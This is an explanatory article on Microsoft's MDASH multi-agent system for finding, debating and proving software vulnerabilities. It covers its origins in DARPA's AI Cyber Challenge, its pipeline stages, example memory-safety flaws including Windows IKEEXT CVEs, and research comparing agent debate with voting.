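# MDASH, Microsoft's multi-agent system for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities

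## What MDASH is and where it came from

MDASH is a Microsoft system that searches source code for security flaws, tries to show that each suspected flaw is real, and proposes fixes. The codename is short for "multi-model agentic scanning harness", and the system coordinates more than 100 AI agents that run on several different language models. Microsoft's Autonomous Code Security team built it, and Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* announced it publicly on 12 May 2026. With MDASH's help, Microsoft researchers had found 16 new vulnerabilities in some of the company's most exposed code, the parts of Windows that handle networking and log-ins. Microsoft rated four of them Critical. The system also took first place on CyberGym, a public benchmark of known flaws in open-source code. Almost all the published evidence about how well MDASH works comes from Microsoft.

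### The basic ideas in a small example

Suppose a server program keeps the guest list for an event. When a guest cancels, this function runs:

```c
void cancel(struct guest *g, const char *note) {
    free(g);                      /* give the memory back */
    if (note != NULL)
        log_note(g->name, note);  /* read it again: the error */
}
```

The call to `free` releases the memory holding the guest's record so that it can be reused. If the guest left a note, the function then reads the guest's name from that same memory, where another part of the program may have since put different data. Programmers call this error a use-after-free. Often nothing visible happens, because the old name is still there. Sometimes the program crashes or logs another guest's details, and in bad cases an attacker who can influence what is stored in the freed memory takes control of the program. The error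 is easy to fix by logging the note before freeing the record.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner did not allow. Whether the guest-list error counts as one depends on who can send a cancellation. The error poses little risk if only the organiser can, but if anybody on the internet can send one with a note attached, an attacker's input can get to the faulty line, which security researchers call reachability. A vulnerability that becomes public usually gets a CVE, an identification number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.

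A cancellation with a note attached would serve as a *proof of concept* (PoC), an input that shows the flaw exists by triggering it. The ordinary program may process this input without any sign of trouble, so testers build a special version with a *sanitizer* inside. This tool tracks which memory is in use and stops the program with a report as soon as the program touches memory it should not. Microsoft names AddressSanitizer as the sanitizer for C and C++ code.

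Suppose the whole guest-list program contains four real vulnerabilities, and a scanning tool reports five findings. Three are real, and the other two are *false positives*, perhaps places where the program frees a record only on a path that ends right there, so the record is never used afterward. The tool's *recall*, the share of the real flaws that it found, is three out of four, or 75%. Either measure can mislead on its own, because a tool could achieve perfect recall by flagging every line or avoid false positives by reporting nothing. Calculating recall also requires knowing the total number of real flaws, which nobody knows for real software. Testers therefore plant flaws on purpose or use an old version whose flaws have since come to light, and the resulting figure holds only for that set of flaws.

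An *agent* here is a language model with a role, instructions, a set of tools and a rule for when to stop. One agent might look only for memory that a program uses after freeing it. The *harness* is the software around the models that hands out tasks, supplies the tools, and collects and checks the results. MDASH has a five-stage pipeline in which auditor agents look for flaws, debater agents argue for and against each finding, and prover agents try to trigger the flaw.

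Real cases differ from the guest list mainly in how far apart the pieces lie. One of the 16 Windows flaws, CVE-2026-33827, is also a use-after-free. A function that handles incoming network packets gave up its claim on a record of the packet's route and used the record again later. Between the two steps came a branch, several checks and some early exits, and three other parts of the system could free the record in the meantime. Neither step looks wrong alone. The best clue, according to Microsoft, lay elsewhere in the code, where the same operation appears in the correct order. (Microsoft presented the 16 flaws as part of May's Patch Tuesday, the monthly day on which it releases security fixes, though the same post dates the fix for this one to April.)

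### How people found flaws before

The oldest method is for a person to read the code. An experienced reviewer can work out what a piece of code is meant to do and notice where it does something else, a skill that is hard to reduce to a rule. But such reviewers are in short supply. Stephen Winchell, the director of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, said in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) that current methods of finding and patching flaws are slow and expensive and depend on a limited workforce. Reviewers can also lose track of how the parts of a large program interact. Another of the 16 Windows flaws, in which a service freed the same piece of memory twice, resulted from code in six files, and nobody looking at only one of them would have seen it.

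Static analysis uses a program to examine code without running it. It is fast and cheap, and it covers rarely used lines as readily as busy ones. A decent static analyser would probably catch the guest-list error, where the use follows the release within two lines, but the Windows case is harder because the two are further apart. Static analysis also produces false positives. Taesoo Kim, Microsoft's vice president of security research, says in the Microsoft interview *From research to reality* that most static scanning warns of a potential bug in a snippet of code without establishing that an attacker can reach it or create the conditions that trigger it. Kim still wants to use the older tools wherever they apply. MDASH's agents can use them to find out, for example, which functions call which, because a language model would have to read every file to work that out, at far greater expense.

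With fuzzing, testers run the program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and wait for a crash. A crash is strong evidence of a flaw, so false positives are few. But a fuzzer finds flaws only in code that its inputs reach. If the guest-list program accepted cancellations only with a valid booking code, random inputs might keep failing that check, and the faulty line might never run. This is one reason even heavily fuzzed software still has flaws. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* gives the example of a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database, which existing fuzzing had missed and Google's AI system Big Sleep found.

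For some years, language models mostly produced noise when used to find vulnerabilities, despite the promise of something like a human reviewer's understanding at a machine's speed. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, says that models often reported false positives and could not take in enough code at once, and it dates the change to 2025. Results were still uneven that year. In May, Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model, without agents or tools, to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, with about one real signal to every 50 false ones. Irregular attributes the cleaner results that followed to both stronger models and more specialised tooling, which leaves open how much each contributed.

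### The AI Cyber Challenge

By then, DARPA had spent two years encouraging people to build the tooling. It ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, and asked teams to build a "cyber reasoning system," which is software that finds and patches vulnerabilities in open-source code by itself. Cybersecurity Dive counted 42 teams in the August 2024 semifinal, and seven advanced to the final. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for their models, and Microsoft supplied expert advice and cloud credits for the semifinal.

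DARPA announced the results of the final on 8 August 2025. The systems had searched 54 million lines of code based on real software, in which the organisers had planted flaws. Between them, the seven teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal, the shares had been 37% and 25%. The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and six in C, and provided 11 patches for such flaws. On average, a patch took 45 minutes and a competition task cost about $152.

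Other percentages have also been published. DARPA first said that 70 flaws had been planted, so Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams found 77% and patched 61%. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, but the counts of 54 found and 43 patched did not change. Its corrected page still describes the 68% in one place as a share of the flaws that the teams identified, but it is a share of all 63, since 43 out of 54 would be 80%. The results also count a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it, so they give only an upper limit on what the winner achieved.

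The winner was Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH. DARPA's scoring favoured fast patching and good analysis of bug reports, and the agency judged the team best at finding and proving vulnerabilities, writing patches, and matching each patch to its flaw. In its own account of the final, Team Atlanta said its greatest difficulty was balancing new ideas against stability, since the system had to keep running throughout a long contest.

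Microsoft's announcement of MDASH refers to Team Atlanta as having won the "$29.5 million" challenge, but that sum is for the competition as a whole. The team received $4 million for winning the final and, like every other finalist, $2 million for reaching it (DARPA, 2024), for a total of $6 million.

### From Team Atlanta to MDASH

Kim, who is also a professor at Georgia Tech, moved to Microsoft with several teammates, many of them current or former doctoral students. Kim attributed the move to the amount of code within reach at Microsoft, which owns Windows and GitHub, one of the largest stores of source code in the world. Several of the newcomers joined the Autonomous Code Security team. Kim now leads a research group called FORGE Labs, which aims to fully automate finding and fixing unknown flaws.

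They brought experience more than a finished product. During the competition, the team had put over 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) through a single OpenAI model, and Kim says that every piece of their work at Microsoft draws on what they learned from it. All seven finalists released their systems as open source, so other companies could build on the same code. Microsoft singles out the lesson that a language model needs a lot of engineering around it before it can audit code to a professional standard. This is the basis for the company's main claim about MDASH, that the lasting advantage lies in the harness and any particular model is replaceable.

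Microsoft's own code also shaped the design. Much of it is private, so language models have not seen it in training and cannot rely on familiar patterns. Windows also has its own conventions about which code may use a piece of memory and when. A research tool can report many uncertain findings, but at Microsoft's scale an engineer has to deal with every finding, and each false positive wastes working time. This helps explain why so much of MDASH checks findings rather than producing them. The system began as an internal project, and the Autonomous Code Security team developed it with two groups of in-house specialists in attacking Windows.

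MDASH now also supplies findings to Project Perception, a larger Microsoft product. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* describes how Perception's "red" agents look for ways into an organisation's systems, "blue" agents decide which risks matter and "green" agents make repairs. MDASH contributes early in this process by reporting a probable flaw in the source code, and Perception then checks whether the flaw exists in the software and network that the organisation actually runs.

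### Timeline

- 12 May 2026: Microsoft announced MDASH. Its own engineers were already using the system, and a small number of customers were testing it in a private preview.
- 2 June 2026: At its Build conference, Microsoft (2026) opened a wider preview to eligible organisations and connected MDASH to Microsoft Defender, its family of security products.
- 27 July 2026: Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, presented a small model meant to do most of MDASH's work at a lower cost. It was the first security model that Microsoft had trained in-house, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers*. Microsoft unveiled Project Perception the same day.
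- 13 August 2026: Suleyman and Gallot updated their post to explain that CyberGym results depend on which of three scoring rules one applies, and that their headline figure used the rule that accepts any crash.
- 8 September 2026: MDASH reached Microsoft's cloud for US government agencies, as announced by Phillips (2026), in *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government*.
- 17 November 2026: Seven new models came out at the Ignite conference, under the heading of Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). One was a second security model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which Europa Press' *Microsoft presenta su nueva familia de modelos MAI* (2026) picked out in its headline. At the same event Microsoft (2026) renamed Project Perception "Microsoft Perception" and moved it from preview to general availability.

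## Preparing the code and dividing the search among auditor agents

In the first stage of a scan, MDASH determines which code to read. A language model cannot take in a large codebase at once. *The Augmented Auditor* (Tellier and Vincent, 2026) estimates that about 3.5 megabytes of raw code fill a context window of one million tokens, and an operating system is many times larger. Much of the code is also of little use to an attacker because outside input never reaches it.

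### Preparing the code

In the prepare stage, MDASH reads the source code and builds indices suited to the programming language, so that later agents can look up a function's definition and the places that use it. It then analyses the project's past commits, or recorded code changes, to map the attack surface and develop threat models. The attack surface is the set of places where untrusted input enters the program. A threat model describes who might attack the program, how and why. Microsoft does not explain what the system looks for in the commits, but a project's history shows where earlier security fixes were made.

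For the guest-list program, the index would link `cancel` to the function that handles web requests. The attack surface would include the cancellation form, which the threat model would list as open to anyone on the internet. An auditor would then read `cancel` with the information that strangers control the note.

Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) reports that the team had rebuilt the pipeline by mid-June 2026, with most of the gains in the prepare and scan stages. The system now separates the code under audit more clearly from code included only for context, and it classifies dependencies by role, regardless of origin. It also recognises more entry points. Maintainers of open-source projects often write fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs into a chosen function, and these show where the maintainers expect untrusted data. Fuzz harnesses may be outside the main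 codebase, so a scan of that codebase alone could miss them.

Mistakes at this point matter because an auditor won't report a flaw in a file it never opens. After the rebuild, MDASH still failed 52 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, and Microsoft traced eight of those failures to the scan stage. In one task, the description mentioned a buffer overflow involving a tag but named no file or function, and MDASH left the relevant code out of its scope. In another, the flaw was in a lexer or parser, the kind of code that breaks input into meaningful pieces, and MDASH prioritized other C code. The second failure is probably a better guide to ordinary use, since a real scan has no description of the flaw to misread, but the system always has to decide what to read first.

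### Older tools and expert knowledge

Conventional program analysis is faster and cheaper than a language model, so MDASH provides its results as databases and tools, and each agent decides when to consult them. One result is the call graph, which shows which functions call which. Another comes from data-flow analysis, which follows a value from where it enters a program to where it is used. Data-flow analysis could trace the guest's note from the web form to `log_note` without any model reading the functions in between.

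CodeQL, one of the tools that Kim mentions, turns source code into a database that people or agents can query. A CodeQL query for a function that launches other programs returns only the real calls, while a plain text search also returns every comment and log message containing the function's name. Unlike a language model, CodeQL also gives the same answer when a query is repeated. Tellier and Vincent, who test software at the security company Synacktiv, use CodeQL to narrow the code to candidate paths for the model to read.

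These tools have their own gaps. A query finds only what somebody thought to describe, and the list of dangerous functions varies by language and library. An analysis can also leave a person with hundreds of paths to check by hand, a task that Tellier and Vincent give to the model. Call graphs can be wrong too. Some programs choose which function to call only while running, and if a tool misses such a link, a reachable flaw may look unreachable. Microsoft's June rebuild included work on the correctness of the call graph, which several later stages also use.

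The security company Quarkslab prepares code in a similar way. Its workflow, described in *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026), starts with a graph of the code and then slices it into smaller pieces for analysis. The workflow found flaws in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, while a human researcher guided the process and checked the findings. The case report does not measure how much the preparation contributed.

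Plugins let experts give MDASH knowledge that is in neither the code nor the model's training. For example, a Windows driver may have to hold a certain lock before it touches a certain record, and only the engineers who work on that part of Windows may know the rule. Microsoft says a plugin can contain information such as the rules for calling kernel functions, the trust boundaries between processes and the permitted sequence of steps in a media decoder. The Windows team added its own code-analysis database. Plugins can also serve later stages, and one helps the provers build test files for CLFS, a Windows logging component.

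A plugin stays useful when Microsoft swaps one model for another, but someone has to write it first. Microsoft has specialists in attacking Windows who can do that. A customer scanning its own code for the first time may have no one comparable, so results from Windows could overstate how well MDASH will work for that customer.

### One narrow question for each auditor

In the scan stage, auditor agents examine candidate code paths and return findings, each with a hypothesis about what goes wrong and evidence from the code. The quality of the evidence matters almost as much as whether the finding is correct. In one CyberGym task, an auditor correctly suspected a use-after-free but described it only as a "risk if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" the memory. The next stage found no concrete path to check and rejected the finding. When Microsoft reran the task with a newer model,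 GPT-5.5, the auditor named the line that called the cleanup function and the pointers the function released.

The main design choice in this stage is to use many narrow auditors instead of one with a broad prompt. Kim explained why in Microsoft's July 2026 interview. An agent told simply to find bugs does find some, but it takes a long time, partly because the prompt doesn't specify what kind to look for. Asking for flaws similar to one particular past vulnerability works much better. According to Kim, putting a hundred such requests into a single prompt fails because the model gets distracted weighing each suspicious line against the other kinds of bug on the list, and may not report the flaw at all. MDASH therefore gives each specialist its own narrow instructions and its own context, and tells it to ignore everything else.

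For the guest list, a specialist in memory lifetimes would check what happens to the record after every call to `free`. It would ignore whether the cancellation form checks the guest's password, because another specialist covers that.

Microsoft is a little inconsistent about which agents it counts in its figure of more than 100. In one part of the announcement, the figure covers all the agents that discover, debate and prove flaws. In another, it refers to specialists that work independently to discover them. Kim also describes the 100 as specialists that each look for one type of flaw, so most of them are presumably auditors.

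The team makes new specialists from past CVEs and their patches, which show both the faulty code and the correction. The team also looks for flaws found in the wild that the existing specialists missed, and a research agent derives a new specialist from them. Adding it requires no change to the rest of the system. This lets MDASH learn from its failures, but each specialist reflects a kind of mistake that people have already found. A specialist built from an old flaw should also do well on that flaw, which matters when testers score the system on past cases.

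Running every specialist agent on every piece of code would be wasteful. *MulVul* (2026), which presents another multi-agent system for finding vulnerabilities, calls it computationally prohibitive to invoke an agent for every type of flaw. It adds that writing each agent's prompt by hand does not scale, so MulVul has one model generate the prompts and another evaluate them. In *VulAgent* (2025), a coordinating agent picks the smallest sufficient set of specialists for the code at hand, with three agents as a fallback in case it omits one that was needed. The June rebuild of MDASH added a similar routing step, which drops clearly irrelevant agents and keeps the strong candidates.

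The auditors are meant to report as many flaws as they can, and MDASH merges their results into one report. This approach also produces false positives. VulAgent's specialists work on the same principle, and their combined reports contain many false positives that later steps have to remove.

### What the specialists add

MDASH also runs a general auditor, with no speciality, on every scan. Kim said it catches more than half of all the bugs, though mostly relatively shallow ones or those in the weakest parts of a codebase. According to Kim, the specialists find particular flaws that the system would otherwise miss.

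If the general auditor finds more than half of the flaws, the specialists add less than half, however many of them there are. The specialists may also report some of the flaws the general auditor finds, but Kim did not discuss this overlap. Suppose a scan turns up 100 real flaws, of which the general auditor reports 55 and the specialists report 80. The specialists report more, but only the 45 flaws that the general auditor missed justify the cost of running them. Those 45 might still be worth far more than the other 55, because one deep flaw in Windows networking code can matter more than dozens of shallow ones, which a cheaper tool might have caught anyway. Kim gave no breakdown by severity, and Microsoft's announcement does not identify which auditor reported which of the 16 Windows flaws.

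The extra finds may also come from repetition. A language model's answers vary between runs, so a hundred specialists give the system up to a hundred chances to notice a vulnerability. A general auditor run a hundred times would also find more than it does in a single pass. To show that the narrow instructions themselves help, Microsoft would have to compare the specialists with a general auditor given the same budget, and it has published no such test.

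Outside research gives some support for narrow instructions. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that prompts naming particular types of flaw led to better detection overall than open-ended ones. Making a prompt more elaborate made little difference. Open-ended prompts could also produce noisy results. The least detailed one produced the longest reports for half of the models, including one with 48 findings, which hallucination might explain. But not every model did best with specific prompts. Claude did, while MiniMax did best with a simple general prompt and worst with the more elaborate of the specific ones.

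*Symbolic Execution Meets Multi-LLM Orchestration* (2026) reports a larger gap between four cooperating agents and a single agent, tested on 31 known vulnerabilities in Rust code. The four agents detected flaws in 26 files (83.9%) and the single agent in 16 (51.6%), though the four took 6.8 minutes per file instead of 4.2. Much of the improvement may come from better preparation of the code rather than better detection of flaws, which weakens the result as evidence for specialisation. The test used KLEE, a tool that explores a program's possible paths and needs code that compiles. The single agent wrote a working wrapper for 18 of the 31 files and the four agents for 28, a gain of ten files that matches the gain in detection. The four agents also had different jobs, such as planning and writing code, whereas MDASH's auditors all do the same job on different types of flaw.

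Another experiment suggests that what an agent knows about the code's correct behaviour may matter more than the wording of its instructions. In *Security Is Relative* (2026), one agent compares vulnerable code with its repaired version and writes a structured specification of what the code should do. A different agent then judges code against that specification. Adding the specification to an otherwise identical prompt raised the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of findings that are real, by 0.09 to 0.35 across the model families. This method resembles MDASH's use of CVEs and their patches to build specialists, and the result is perhaps the best independent support for that part of the design.

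The surrounding system's benefit also depends on the model it uses. On the related task of repairing flaws, *ExploreRepair* (2026) reports that a group of specialised agents beat a general coding agent by 27.8 percentage points when both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but by only 5.3 points when both used GPT-5.6-Luna. Forescout, a security company, found that the most capable models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, could find and exploit vulnerabilities without complex prompts. Using single prompts, though still within an agent framework, Forescout discovered four unknown flaws in OpenNDS, a program that manages log-ins to public Wi-Fi, including one its analysts had missed in an earlier manual review.

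Microsoft and OpenAI evidently both think that dividing the search is worthwhile, but their recent work on the Linux kernel also leaves open how much it helps. Zhang's *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used MDASH to investigate the kernel, which led to 59 reports to its developers, 33 CVEs and 38 accepted fixes. A week earlier, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* had announced 948 flaws in the same kernel from a single run. OpenAI's pipeline divides the search between "scout" and "analyst" agents, but it runs on the company's own security model, and OpenAI reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. The two totals are not comparable, because OpenAI counted flaws that its own pipeline had validated and Microsoft counted reports sent to the kernel's developers.

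### An example: one block of memory with two owners

CVE-2026-33824, the double free mentioned earlier, is Microsoft's best example of a flaw that needs a specialist. It was in IKEEXT, the Windows service that negotiates keys for encrypted connections such as VPNs.

The error is easiest to see in the guest list. Suppose that each guest's record does not contain the name itself but only a pointer, the address of a separate block of memory that holds the name. The program now needs a second copy of the record for a queue:

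```c
*copy = *g;                       /* copies the pointer, not the name */
copy->name = strdup(g->name);     /* gives the copy a name of its own */
```

The first line alone makes a shallow copy, so both records hold the same address. Each record has its own clean-up routine, which frees the memory there. The program therefore frees the same block twice, once when it finishes with the queue and again when it removes the guest. By the second time, another part of the program may be using that memory. The second line prevents this by making a deep copy, which gives each record its own block.

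IKEEXT lacked the equivalent of the second line. When it put a reassembled network message back in the queue for processing, it copied the surrounding record byte by byte, including a pointer to a 16-byte block. The service could then free the same block twice, once through the queued record and once through the record of the connection. IKEEXT runs with some of the highest privileges in Windows, so an attacker who exploited the error could take control of the machine without logging in, if its owner had set it up to accept such connections.

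Microsoft gives the six source files placeholder names and describes what each contributed:

| File | Part in the error |
|---|---|
| `ike_A.c` | Makes the shallow copy |
| `ike_B.c` | Holds the origin of the shared pointer and an earlier temporary copy |
| `ike_C.c` | Frees the block when it should not |
| `ike_D.c` | Frees the block again, and elsewhere handles the same kind of copy correctly |
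| `ike_E.c` | Fills the block with data from outside |
| `ike_F.c` | Directs incoming messages and reads the block between the two releases |

The correct code in `ike_D.c` is the strongest evidence that the shallow copy was a mistake. It copies a record and immediately gives the copy its own block. An auditor that compares the two places can see that the other lacks the second step. Microsoft says it designed its specialists to make such comparisons.

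Outside researchers have confirmed the error. Chen and Miller (2026), in *CVE-2026-33824*, worked from the compiled program and traced the same shared pointer to the same two releases. STAR Labs (2026) compared the code before and after the patch and found that Microsoft had added the missing deep copy, both here and in a related function that renews keys. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and set a repair deadline of 21 August 2026 (stack.watch, *Windows Internet Key Exchange (IKE) Service Extensions Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2026).

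Who or what found the flaw is less clear. Chen and Miller credit WARP and MORSE, Microsoft's two groups of Windows attack specialists, and do not mention MDASH. Microsoft's announcement credits the discovery of the 16 flaws to close collaboration between those groups and the MDASH team. The accounts are compatible, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the comparison across files was done by an auditor agent and how much by a person following up a lead.

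### Would a single model have missed it?

Microsoft discusses this flaw, and the use-after-free in the Windows networking code, under the heading "Why single-model systems missed this bug". It argues there that a single model would be likely to fail. It does not report that anyone ran a single-model system on the code, though the heading suggests that someone did and that the system failed. It also names no rival system or model and gives no number of attempts.

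The argument holds for a model that sees only one function or one file. But by 2026 an ordinary coding agent could search a codebase and open any file in it, so such a restricted model is a weak baseline. Sean Heelan's 2025 discovery of a Linux vulnerability also shows that a single model could sometimes succeed without agents.

Chen and Miller's analysis weakens the argument a little further. They report that the function that queues the record makes a deep copy of the buffer with the reassembled message but leaves the pointer to the 16-byte block unchanged. A careful reader of that function would therefore have had a hint that something was missing, but would still have needed to find both places that free the block to confirm it.

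Microsoft could run a fair test by giving one agent the pre-patch version of IKEEXT and the same model, tools and budget as MDASH, then counting how many of, say, 20 attempts reported the double free. It would also need to run MDASH that many times, since a system that finds a flaw once may not find it every time. Microsoft may already have part of the answer, because if the general auditor was running during the original scan, its logs should record whether it reported the flaw.

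The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the June rebuild, in which Microsoft kept the same models and changed only the pipeline. The CyberGym score rose from 88.45% to 96.5%, with the later figure scored under the rule that accepts any crash. This is evidence that the software around the models matters. But the rebuild changed the scoping, threat models, call graph and routing together, so their effects can't be separated. Both versions also used many agents, so the comparison doesn't show how a single well-equipped agent would have done.

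### Where the search is weak

Kim named two kinds of flaw that agents still struggle to find. One is the side channel, where a program leaks a secret through something other than its output, such as its running time. For example, a password check that stops at the first wrong character takes slightly longer when the guess starts with more correct characters, so an attacker who measures the difference can work out the password piece by piece. The code still gives correct answers, so an agent has to reason about how the program performs as well as what it computes to notice the leak.

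The other is a departure from a formal specification. A network standard might require a server to reject a message in which a certain field appears twice, and a server that accepts it may be open to attack even if its code is tidy and never misuses memory. Kim's explanation is that language models are good with loose, unstructured material, but here they must check the code against the exact wording of a standard. The comparison that exposed the IKEEXT error may not help either, because a programmer who misread the standard may have made the same mistake everywhere. *Security Is Relative* reports a similar problem. In 73% of the flaws that its system missed, the judging agent had a specification but confidently and wrongly concluded that the vulnerable code complied with it.

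MDASH also needs source code. Many Windows device drivers come without it, and Kim described support for such programs as work still to be done. People can analyse them with a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code from the compiled program, as Chen and Miller did for IKEEXT. In June, Microsoft said that MDASH also did not yet fully support code generated by lex and yacc, two old tools that produce code for reading structured text, and that this had caused some failures in producing proofs of concept. Such code often handles input directly from outside, where an attacker would look first.

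## Checking findings by debate and proving them with a crash

Auditors report anything that might be a flaw, so many of their findings are false. In the validate stage, debaters argue over each finding. In the dedupe stage, MDASH merges findings that describe the same flaw. In the prove stage, provers try to trigger the flaw.

### A developer against an attacker

Kim told Microsoft's interviewer that the idea for the debate came from experience. When security researchers report a bug, the developer often replies that the program is behaving as intended and documented, even if it has crashed. MDASH therefore has one agent play the developer and defend the code, perhaps by arguing that the other side has misread the design. Another agent plays an exploit writer and argues that the flaw is worth fixing because of what an attacker could do with it. They debate whether an attacker can reach the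 code and whether the flaw is exploitable.

For the guest list, the developer agent might argue that only the organiser can cancel a booking. The attacker agent could answer by pointing to the public cancellation form. The dispute then depends on a fact that either agent can check in the code.

Kim said the personas are supposed to reach a consensus, but also agreed when the interviewer asked whether the majority rules. If doubt remains, MDASH marks the finding as lower-confidence, and the later stages spend more effort on it. A finding that the debaters try and fail to refute becomes more credible.

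The debaters can also reject a finding outright. In 10 of the 52 CyberGym tasks that MDASH failed in June, they dismissed the flaw it was supposed to find. One of these was the vaguely described use-after-free mentioned earlier. Microsoft has not published the rule that separates a doubtful finding from a rejected one. This rule matters because the provers can still confirm a doubtful finding but never see a rejected one.

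### Does arguing help?

In *Let the Trial Begin*, Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025) tested a system much like this one. One agent lists possible flaws in a function, another defends the code as its author, a moderator summarises both sides and a review board decides. The test used 435 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a very similar harmless one, and a pair counted as correct only if the system judged both functions correctly. Using GPT-4o, the system got 18.6% of the pairs right, compared with 9.2% for a single agent. Additional training for the moderator raised the score to 22.1%. The author agent seems to prevent false alarms. When the researchers removed it from the version with the trained moderator, the score fell to 14.5%, and the share of pairs in which the system flagged both functions rose from 35.4% to 63.7%.

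These scores are low, though. The system got fewer pairs right than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each function, because it usually gave both versions the same verdict. Running it on the whole test also cost about $32, compared with $8.10 for the single agent, and the researchers did not try a single agent with the larger budget.

*Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which used the same collection of code, reports a clearer gain from debate. One agent checks a function against secure-coding rules, another compares it with past flaws, and a third imagines an attack and works backwards. They debate only if they disagree. On a set of pairs reserved for tuning, a majority vote without debate got 21.7% right, one round of debate got 26.5%, and two rounds got 30.4%. On the main test, the system got 40% right but flagged 40% of the harmless functions.

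The same paper reports that debate correctly settled 389 of 542 initial disagreements, while a majority vote settled only 49. The voting figure is hard to believe, because choosing at random between the two possible verdicts would have got about 271 right.

In other research, voting did better than debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two methods on seven general benchmarks covering subjects such as arithmetic and medicine. Five copies of a small Qwen model averaged 76.9% with a simple majority vote and 73.8% with the best form of debate, while a single copy averaged 72.1%. The ranking was the same with a small Llama model.

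They also proved, for a simplified model of debate, that talking does not make agents more accurate on average. Suppose an agent believes in the correct answer with probability *p*, gives its own belief a weight of *A*, and then hears *n* answers from similar agents, each correct with probability *p*. Some agents move toward the correct answer and others away from it, but the expected share of weight on that answer is (*Ap* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*), which is still *p*.

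The proof assumes that agents learn only which answers the others chose. A debater that finds the public cancellation form in another file adds new evidence, so the proof does not apply. An experiment on data cleaning suggests that this difference matters. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026), critics that could only comment made another agent's work worse with all six prompts tested. The harm disappeared once the critics could run code on the data. Claude did best when the critics could run code and it accepted only criticism that cited specific evidence, scoring 0.867 against 0.814 when working alone. Without the evidence requirement, it agreed with 95.3% of the criticism.

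This tendency to give in may explain why longer debates do worse. In the mock trial, the score fell from 22.1% with one round to 20.0% with two and 18.6% with three, as the author agent conceded more of the alleged flaws. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* also found that accuracy dropped after the second round, and attributed the drop to the length of the discussion. Microsoft does not say how many rounds MDASH allows.

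A single agent with good tools may be able to do much of the same checking. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) used agents to filter warnings from conventional static analysers, and the best agent cut the false-positive rate on one benchmark from 98.3% to 6.3%. Prompting a model without tools cut it only to 23.0%. Weaker models did not consistently benefit from the tools, and discarding real flaws by mistake remained a concern. MDASH's debaters probably have a harder job, because they check findings from other language models, and the same things may mislead both.

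### When all the debaters are wrong

Agreement between debaters is strongest as evidence when they make different mistakes. If three debaters each misjudge one finding in five, independently of one another, all three will be wrong about the same finding less than 1% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, that figure could be as high as 20%, and each of those wrong verdicts will be unanimous. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models do tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

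*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes unanimous errors in both directions. Ten agents reviewed a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that would have let an attacker learn something from its responses to altered messages, and all ten endorsed it. Another agent, starting afresh, compiled the library and ran three test cases. The responses that should have differed were identical, which showed that the flaw did not exist.

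In the other case, the agents unanimously rejected a real integer overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library. They believed triggering it would take a file of at least 174 megabytes, too large for an attacker to plausibly deliver. Another agent, asked to look for better inputs, found one of 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw became CVE-2026-41254. Agarwal worked alone and changed the method along the way, so the project can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. But in both cases, the agents corrected a unanimous verdict by finding new information about the program that another vote would not have revealed.

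MDASH partly remedies this by using a second leading model as an independent check on the first. In Agarwal's project, a critic from a different model family removed about five false findings that had survived the earlier reviews. But how independent MDASH's models are depends on the configuration. In one of Microsoft's June experiments, all the models that searched for flaws and debated them came from OpenAI, and only the prover, Claude Opus 4.6, came from another company.

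### Merging reports of the same flaw

With so many auditors, several may report the same flaw in different words. MDASH merges findings that are equivalent in meaning, and Microsoft gives grouping by patch as an example. In IKEEXT, one specialist could report that the service frees a block of memory twice, and another that it reads the block after the first free. Both errors come from the same shallow copy, and adding the missing deep copy fixes both, so the two reports would belong together. Matching them by location would be less reliable because they point to different files.

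Merging duplicate reports before the prove stage keeps provers from building the same input several times and engineers from rereading the same finding. Because merging comes after the debate, a real flaw may also get several chances to pass the debate. If three auditors report it and the debaters reject two of the reports as too vague, the third can still go forward.

Merging reports can also hide a flaw. STAR Labs found that Microsoft's patch also added the deep copy to a second function, which renews keys. If a system had merged reports about the two functions, a developer might have repaired only the first. Merging too little makes a system appear to have found more flaws than it has. Microsoft has published no error rate for this stage.

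### What a prover has to do

Kim divides the prover's task into two problems. The first is reachability, which means getting the input to the faulty code. The second, which Kim calls the constraint, is creating the conditions under which that code goes wrong. In the guest list, any cancellation reaches `cancel`, but only a cancellation with a note triggers the error.

In Kim's example, the prover creates a PDF that crashes a PDF viewer, and anyone who doubts the finding can open the same file and see the crash. Kim admits that the crash alone shows that something is wrong but not exactly what.

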